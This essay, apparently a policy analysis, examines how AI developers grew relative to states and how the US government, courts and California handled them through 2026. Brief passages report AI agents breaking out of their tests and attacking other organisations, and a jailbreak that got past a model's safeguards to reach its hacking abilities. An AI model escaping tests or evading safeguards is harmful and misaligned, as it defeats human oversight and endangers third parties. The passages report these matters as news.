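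OpenAI may have looked for a government sponsor before it turned to Microsoft. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, relays an allegation that Altman sought funding for OpenAI in 2017 by telling American officials that China had begun a vast programme to build human-level AI. Intelligence agencies reportedly found no evidence of the programme, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". If the allegation is true, the US government had an early chance to sponsor the firm and did not take it.

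The developers cross borders too. DeepMind is a London laboratory with a Californian owner, and the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, include MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. But the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips in May 2025, which puts most of it under one government's jurisdiction.

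### What states and older firms supplied

Ilya Sutskever's career links public research, an established company and a new developer. He studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks Canadian public bodies helped keep going even when most researchers had lost interest in it. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two Nvidia gaming chips. Google bought their small company the next year and employed Sutskever until he became the first research director of OpenAI, a laboratory that meant to rival Google. Padgett and Powell would use the term "transposition" for the way he carried the technique from one kind of organization into another.

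Public money of this kind does not make a developer an arm of the state. Roman emperors built roads that Paul travelled, but they did not send him to preach. The Canadian agencies likewise had no say in what OpenAI built.

Governments were more deliberate about chips. Taiwan's government provided almost half of the original capital of TSMC, which AI chip designers rely on to make their chips, and in 2022 the US Congress voted large subsidies for chip factories. Since October 2022, the US has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which gave American developers an advantage but lost Nvidia customers. The second Trump administration later reversed its own ban on one Nvidia chip, the H20, and then allowed sales of the more powerful H200. According to Public Seminar's review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* (2026), Srnicek attributes these reversals to a conflict within the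 industry, because Nvidia wants to sell everywhere, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to keep the best hardware from foreign competitors. If he is right, the companies were helping to make the policy as well as benefiting from it.

Defence contracts came too late to explain how the developers began. According to the same review, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta changed their policies to normalise cooperation with the American military from early 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with Anthropic's current revenue.

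Katharina Pistor, a professor at Columbia Law School, argues in The Korea Times' *The tech brotherhood wants sovereignty* that courts denied people any property rights in the data they produce, while legislatures confirmed the claims of companies that had cleaned, organised and stored it. On this view, the law had already given AI developers a less visible kind of help by favouring their access to a main raw material, so they did not grow where law was absent. Her argument works better for personal data than for books, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case authors brought over pirated copies of their books.

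Established technology firms did more for the AI developers than any government did. They supplied money, compute and the central technique. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and Claude are based, and anyone could use it. Google also had its own AI chips and DeepMind, yet OpenAI was the first to attract a mass audience with a chatbot. A dominant company can evidently train people and develop tools for its future competitors without meaning to, much as Mesopotamian officials developed writing that traders later used.

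### Bremmer's change of emphasis

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, at first saw technology firms mainly as rivals of states. In 2021 he called the emerging order "technopolar", meaning that the largest firms had become geopolitical powers in their own right. His main example in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* was the firms' response to the storming of the US Capitol that January. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used, though no government had told them to. Bremmer divided companies into globalists, which want states to leave them alone, nationalists, which serve their home states, and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to replace states. He conceded that states create corporations and control the territory where their servers, money and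 staff are.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, rejected the idea the next year in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He pointed out that Washington imposed its chip restrictions even though they harmed Apple and Intel. Musk, supposedly a model techno-utopian, had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and would have to follow European rules to run it. Drezner's argument is the stronger one. The suspensions of 2021 show that companies can act without orders, but not that they could win a dispute with a determined government.

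Bremmer's *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) describes a "fusion" of technology firms and the state. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he explains that the United States and China had restricted trade in advanced technology, which hurt globalist companies such as Apple and helped those close to Washington, such as Microsoft. Meanwhile, he writes, some founders who had once wanted to escape the state were trying to capture it. His main reason for the fusion is that AI and other advanced technologies cannot grow to full scale without state support. He contrasts the United States, where a few firms and their leaders increasingly shape public policy, with China, where companies serve the goals of the Communist Party.

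This account fits the recent history of AI developers better than Bremmer's earlier one, but it relies heavily on Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then led DOGE, a government cost-cutting office. Musk left government within weeks of the article and quarrelled publicly with Trump, so at least in his case, the fusion depended on one president's favour.

### Singh and Reuel's framework and the case of DeepSeek

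Firms and states can also help each other without merging. Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship as a contest that one side must lose. They sort interactions by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other, then divide each category into political, economic and technical means.

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **A firm acts** | DeepSeek's models support Chinese government services | OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4 that overseers would need |
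| **A state acts** | The Trump administration removes AI rules and promotes Stargate | The European Union sets legal duties and fines firms that break them |

DeepSeek is Singh and Reuel's main Chinese case. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in July 2023 with money from his hedge fund. In January 2025 its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip sales. Singh and Reuel cite reports that hundreds of products and government services in China already use DeepSeek's models, including surveillance systems that report to the security services. Rules from 2023 require DeepSeek's answers to reflect "core socialist values", and it censors subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese officials present its success as proof that American restrictions have not held China back.

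Like OpenAI, DeepSeek was started by private individuals and not designed by a ministry. But the Chinese state was already restricting large technology companies. From late 2020 it fined them, refused mergers and, according to Public Seminar, blocked a $34 billion share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology firm. The Council on Foreign Relations sees little doubt that the Chinese Communist Party is in command, even though its interests and those of the firms sometimes differ. A private start is therefore weak evidence of a firm's later independence if the state can supervise it this closely.

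Singh and Reuel's framework describes such exchanges well, but they acknowledge that they have no indicator of how much power either side gains. They also leave out later effects, such as a government's growing dependence on a company's surveillance system. Because they count ordinary obedience to the law as strengthening the state, almost any company can fit the framework. In one passage they call Stargate's $500 billion an intended investment by the US Department of Energy, but their case study describes a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. The difference matters to the question of who raised the developers, because Washington contributed mainly political support and the venture's backers had to find the money.

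### Are technology billionaires using the state, or is the state using them?

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of six short essays, includes conflicting views on whether technology firms are using the state or the state is using them. Maha Rafi Atal argues that technology billionaires want to use state power, despite what they say about escaping it. Special classes of shares let founders keep control of large companies, which gives them more freedom to pursue political aims. She puts their donations to Trump's 2024 campaign at nearly $400 million. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler think the state is conscripting the firms into its rivalry with China. Apple tried to stay neutral and moved some production to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving to the United States. Intel, which was struggling, welcomed subsidies for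 building American factories.

Alina Utrata offers the most striking evidence of capture. She argues that whoever controls a government's computers can bypass officials and legislators, and cites court documents showing that members of Musk's cost-cutting office could read and alter Treasury payment code. But Musk led that office as a temporary government employee, and his authority ended when he left. He was more like a governor whom an emperor appoints and can dismiss than like the Medici, who had their own following. Taggart and Schindler's account is more convincing for most companies, though that doesn't mean the state can get whatever it wants from them.

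Drezner, who also contributed to the forum, compares how long firms and states stay at the top. None of the ten most valuable companies of 1980, and only one from 2000, was still in the top ten in 2025, while all ten of the largest economies of 2000 were. A company can drop out of the top ten and remain powerful, but the figures suggest that AI firms may have far less time than the medieval church did to make their position permanent.

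### What remains of the thesis

AI firms could have grown in a gap even with help from established powers, much as the East India Company grew beyond its royal charter. It matters more whether the founders took orders from their sponsors and whether they could later replace them.

The three developers began outside the control of states. Governments paid for some of the science and helped to build the chip industry, but none decided that DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should exist or what it should build. The developers were much less separate from older technology firms, whose people, techniques and money they used. One could reasonably treat them all as one American industry and date its rise from the early internet, which public money helped to create. The thesis would then still hold, but the new power would be the whole industry, with the AI laboratories as its latest branch, and public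 sponsorship would be a larger part of its origins.

The case for interstitial emergence is strongest for the years from 2010 to 2022. Before about 2023, few officials foresaw what model training would lead to, which fits Mann's emphasis on unforeseen consequences. Officials have since had ample warning, and American policy has deliberately left developers considerable freedom. *How technology is reshaping the world order* (2026) attributes such restraint to the firms' value to governments that want economic growth and national security. Growth that officials watch and welcome is closer to sponsorship than to interstitial emergence.

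Corporate sponsorship has had different results for the three developers. Google owned DeepMind and could refuse it legal independence. Microsoft had a contract with OpenAI and a stake in its profits, but no seat on its board. It had almost no warning before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Microsoft could not control OpenAI, but it could have hired most of its staff, so OpenAI's independence was fragile. OpenAI has since added suppliers besides Microsoft.

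Anthropic survived the failure of Bankman-Fried's businesses, its largest early investor, although it had already received their money. It now has its own revenue and several competing suppliers, so it has the strongest case of the three for meeting the condition about means. Google can reorganise or close DeepMind by an internal decision, but its minority stake in Anthropic gives it no such power there.

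## Are AI firms changing how states work?

A firm can begin outside the state and grow rich without changing how anyone is governed. For Mann's claim to hold in full, AI firms must also have changed the form of states, meaning their offices, laws, revenues or ways of recruiting. Influence on policy is not enough, since a company's money may help to elect a friendly senator while every ministry carries on as before. Reliance on a supplier is not enough either, since an army can use a firm's software every day and keep the same chain of command. States have long relied on arms makers and banks, which have also long influenced policy. Influence or reliance can lead to a change in how the state is organised, but evidence of either does not show that such a change has happened.

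### Election money

Two political funding networks spent heavily on opposite sides of AI policy in the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, while its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised.

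Both networks could claim successes. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. They included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Its higher success rate means little because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

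A Democratic primary in New York in June was a better test. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

The networks then held back, putting only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to a count by The Intercept relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the late money was wasted. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI regulations that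 the group's donors oppose.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, spent more than $445 million, nearly four times what both networks spent together. His political aims go well beyond AI, and he got little for the money. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of it went to a failed campaign for a Senate seat in Texas.

The midterm results do not clearly show that voters punished the AI industry, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) does describe Democrats who won in Texas and Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. It is safer to conclude that AI donors helped to defeat one legislator they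 opposed but could not determine the makeup of the next Congress.

AI firms may not need to change how states work. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 opponents can stop it. Blocking laws is probably the most valuable thing donors can get for their money, and it doesn't change how the state is organised. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the campaign, which is further evidence that AI firms do not act as a single network.

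### OpenAI and California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

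California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with the state's AI law must register. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists the conditions. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, under which the state designates "independent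 verification organizations".

Yet neither law requires developers to be audited, and a developer that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability if its AI later causes harm. The rules OpenAI backed therefore bind auditors more than developers and could help OpenAI in court. In 2024 it opposed a much stricter Californian bill, which Newsom vetoed. Its support in 2026 is weak evidence that it wants strict regulation.

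The laws matter more as a change in government, because they give a state agency new work. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Another new law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), so some developers will have to hire an auditor.

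### Governments as customers

Officials rely on AI firms more directly when they use the firms' models. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Froman reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said American military and intelligence agencies already used Claude extensively, and that it was the first major large language model on the government's classified networks. Amodei's company sells Claude, and his statement shows that the agencies used it but not that they depended on it. The Pentagon also had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals.

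Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, is more concerned with who sets the terms of use. He says Washington left private firms largely unregulated so that they would build the best systems, and expected to use those systems as it wished. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to an open conflict in early 2026. Froman asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology, and whether citizens remain sovereign if their government can use it without restriction. But a supplier's conditions apply only to its own product, so they give the firm power over the state only if nobody else sells an equally good product without those conditions.

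States rely more deeply on a firm when it can see things that officials cannot. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that AI companies are stepping into roles that intelligence and defence agencies once held. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target US Navy warships. It also reported that someone based in China had used Claude for work on an undersea weapons system. If these accounts are accurate, the company learned of military threats because the people behind them were its customers.

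Banks are in a similar position with criminals' money, but governments tell banks what to report, while AI firms still largely decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell. Newman's conclusion that private companies are now geopolitical actors goes further than her examples require, since the navy still has to defend the ships. But a government could not easily replace an AI firm in this area, because only the firm holds the records.

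### Nvidia, Aramco and "sovereign AI"

Most countries have no frontier AI developer of their own. Froman contrasts the $47 billion or so that Europe is putting into AI infrastructure with the at least $650 billion of AI-related investment that American firms planned for 2026 alone. Companies now offer to help other countries build national capacity, which they call "sovereign AI". Nvidia defines this as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. It is working with more than ten countries, including India, Denmark and Japan. In 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which has computing projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI has also launched an education version of ChatGPT in Estonia, and El Salvador has a similar arrangement to use Musk's Grok in its public schools.

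Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these offers with the history of Western oil companies in the Middle East. They read Nvidia's blog posts about sovereign AI up to December 2025 and material from cloud firms and other developers. They liken Nvidia mainly to Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, which American firms owned when it developed Saudi Arabia's oil.

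Aramco described its business as a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to tell appealing stories about it. King Ibn Saud was using new transport and communications to extend his authority, and Aramco made itself indispensable to that effort. Its historians also helped him press his claims to land in the southern desert. In return, the company retained the royal support it needed to keep extracting oil.

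Nvidia also talks of partnership and promises governments technological leadership. It has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and it teaches engineers from the Saudi government and universities to develop and deploy models. The trainees learn real skills, but on Nvidia's products. In Japan, the company has lobbied the government to generate more electricity for AI.

The history of oil in Iran suggests that a technical remedy can displace a political argument. When Iranians disputed wages, profits and control of production, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered with formulas for calculating royalties. Negotiators then argued over the formula, which made it harder to ask who should control the oil. Yew and colleagues think "sovereign clouds" do something similar. American firms promise European customers that their data will stay in Europe, under encryption and other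 controls. Amazon's version has a European board and European staff, and Froman thinks it may be as close to digital sovereignty as America's allies can get. But American cloud firms can still cut off a customer, and the American CLOUD Act can require them to hand over data.

Oil is a poor comparison in two important respects, both of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies paid for access to something the host country already had, whereas AI firms sell the host their own product. Companies can also extract oil only where it lies, while AI firms present AI as something any country can develop.

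The two relationships are also likely to end differently. By 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners, and it kept selling the oil. A government that took over a data centre would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and it would need foreign firms for new chips and probably for better models. Oil also paid for the growth of the Saudi state, while a government has to find the money for sovereign AI. The Aramco comparison is therefore a better guide to how companies win a government's consent than to what happens afterwards. Most of the evidence about how AI firms win that consent comes from marketing, which contains the firms' promises but not the terms of their contracts.

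Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. If a country's own engineers could run and replace the system after the supplier left, the deal has added to the state's infrastructural power. Otherwise it has mainly made the state more dependent on the supplier. So far these deals have given governments equipment and training, and Estonian schools that use ChatGPT are still part of the national school system.

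### Why firms asked for regulation

In September 2026 some leading American developers asked for more state control over themselves. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. A few days later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he argued for slowing the development of new models until safeguards caught up, and thought the most effective way was to regulate every frontier developer in the United States. The rules would require transparency, outside audits and evaluators who work permanently inside the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

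There are good reasons to take these requests at face value. AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked other organisations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned to air his concerns about the technology, and later that month OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so even a sincere company would want a rule that binds them too. The Hanseatic League had similar trouble with reluctant towns. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

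Self-interest is also a plausible explanation. Established companies can afford auditors more easily than new ones, a federal law might replace stricter state laws, and a slower pace benefits the companies that are ahead. Brockman had also been giving his own money to a campaign for light regulation the year his company asked for mandatory rules.

A company can be both sincere and self-interested, and the details of what it asks for are better evidence of its motives than its tone. Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's capability-based rules would fall mainly on the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports the sincere reading. If either firm later asked for protection from lawsuits, or for a licence required of every newcomer, that would strengthen the self-interested reading. OpenAI's support for the Californian laws is closer to that kind of request, because the laws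 might help the company in court.

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that President Trump ruled out federal AI regulation even though industry leaders had asked for it. Medieval kings strengthened the crown by granting similar requests from townspeople, but the American government mostly passed up the chance to strengthen itself this way.

### The White House accord

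Trump offered the companies a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control within each company:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from hacking other systems
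- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is ordinary corporate risk management. No federal agency supervises the companies, and a company that breaks its word faces no penalty. The accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the firms can still decide how far their own oversight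 extends.

A former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS agreements have to be verifiable and enforceable, so government lawyers write "will" or "shall", whereas the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), include the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The companies did make a promise, but nobody could enforce it in court.

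An earlier set of promises suggests that companies may not all stand by such agreements when the president changes. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies that were more detailed than the accord. Google and Salesforce later reported progress on theirs. But when a reporter asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep the commitments under Trump, only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024).

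### A task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is to coordinate federal policy and deal with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. The announcement gave it no stated powers and no role in enforcing the accord.

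Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes, and the firm's founders are among the main donors to Leading the Future. The industry can therefore expect at least one member to understand its point of view. This gives it influence but falls well short of capture, because the president can dismiss Kupor at will.

Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the companies, as it did when banks worked out risk models with their regulators. A bank's supervisor can reject its risk model and make it hold more capital, but the Force has no stated power to do anything comparable to an AI developer. Clayton also thinks "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, which relays his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

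Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 the companies were to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce their controls. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, for example by seeing whether a company has hired an auditor in time. But the companies still hire the auditors themselves, and the board review is only an aim.

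### Self-regulation or the start of supervision?

Washington had barely started overseeing AI safety when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on safety reporting, so it had little public oversight to hand over to AI firms. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for review before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, according to the accounting firm EY. The order left most of the checking with the companies, although the government could have taken it over at that point.

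Supervision might still grow out of the accord. Its text says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and National Law Review suggests it may matter more as a model for legislation than as an agreement. Financial audits in the United States developed this way. Most large listed companies already hired outside auditors before Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s. But Congress acted after a stock-market crash and created an agency to enforce the rules. A voluntary system can also delay legislation by giving lawmakers a reason to wait. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, thinks this is the accord's purpose and paraphrased its first point as "We agree not to be regulated".

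| Measure | New duty on AI developers | Change in government |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order of June 2026 | None, since the review is voluntary | A Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws |
| White House accord | A promise that no court can enforce | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | A coordinating group of existing officials |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | None, though an audit may reduce liability | A register of auditors and a power to designate verifiers |

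California has changed its government more than Washington has. Its legislature created the register by statute, so a later governor cannot abolish it alone, as Trump did with Biden's order. Elsewhere, established regulators are making new policy with powers they already had. The European Central Bank, for example, gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

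By December 2026, AI firms met Mann's condition about change only weakly. A register, a clearinghouse and a committee are real but small responses to the new technology. The papacy took generations to reshape royal government, so modest changes after about four years of public attention do not rule out larger ones later. An agency that could appoint the auditors, read their reports and stop a release would be a clear sign of public supervision. If a legislature instead let company-controlled bodies make the final decision on which models are safe, it would have given those bodies a public task.

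## Can states still command AI firms?

The companies signed the White House accord willingly, so it is poor evidence of who commands whom. A government's power over a firm is easier to judge when the two want different things. In 2026 American officials and AI developers disagreed about how the military could use Claude and who could have the newest models. That November, President Trump took sides in a dispute over who should run Nvidia.

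### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to its later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. The two it kept barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

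Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations, for example if a model stopped working during one. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use a tool it had bought, within the law.

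After the talks failed, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security and called it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Associated Press (2026) dates the designation to that month, but Hegseth sent the formal notices on 4 March. He used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

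The order to contractors was probably the most dangerous of these measures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's compute. If the order had lasted and they had obeyed it, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the two laws. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

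On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 supply-chain security law and bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation that was already under way. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company had called for AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security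 risk, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. Its main argument is that when Congress used the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, it had hostile foreign actors in mind, such as a supplier that secretly sabotages a system. The majority took the word to mean arranging, operating or controlling, so a supplier's motives did not matter. Anthropic objects that this reading could cover every government contractor. The objection has some force, since nearly all software companies control how their products work. The government's best reply is that few products decline a task while someone is relying on them. Anthropic also complains that Hegseth gave it no chance to respond before he applied the label. The majority acknowledged procedural shortcomings but considered them harmless because a hearing would not have changed his decision.

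The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case anyway, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

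Neither side got what it wanted. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not make Anthropic sell the model without conditions. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has tested that figure. Investors still bought its shares eagerly in November. A contract gave the state a way to punish Anthropic, but the Pentagon was only one of the company's many customers.

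The dispute is also a rare test of whether the military depends on one developer. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that, after the talks collapsed, they also used it in the war with Iran. Replacing Claude evidently took time, but by 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department no longer used it for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing a battlefield, which goes well beyond the two limits in its petition. If Michael is right that the department has stopped using Claude for war, the military's dependence lasted months.

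### Who may use a new model?

Anthropic fought the Pentagon's label in court for months, but it obeyed an order from the Commerce Department within hours. The order, a letter dated 12 June 2026, required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, including foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

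The government was concerned about a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards to reach Mythos's hacking abilities. CNN learned that Amazon had reported it (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon therefore helped bring about a shutdown at a company in which it had invested billions. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

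The state clearly prevailed. Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and removed the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic also promised to tell the government about malicious uses of its models, and Commerce kept the right to restore the controls.

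National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It is uncertain whether the law allows this. Congress wrote these controls mainly for goods and technology that leave the country, and using a model over the internet does not give the user a copy of it. No court had to decide, because Anthropic negotiated. Waiting for a judge would have kept its best products off the market, and knowingly breaking export law is a crime.

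OpenAI agreed to restrict a model release without being ordered to. In late June the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. According to a memo quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a step towards a public launch.

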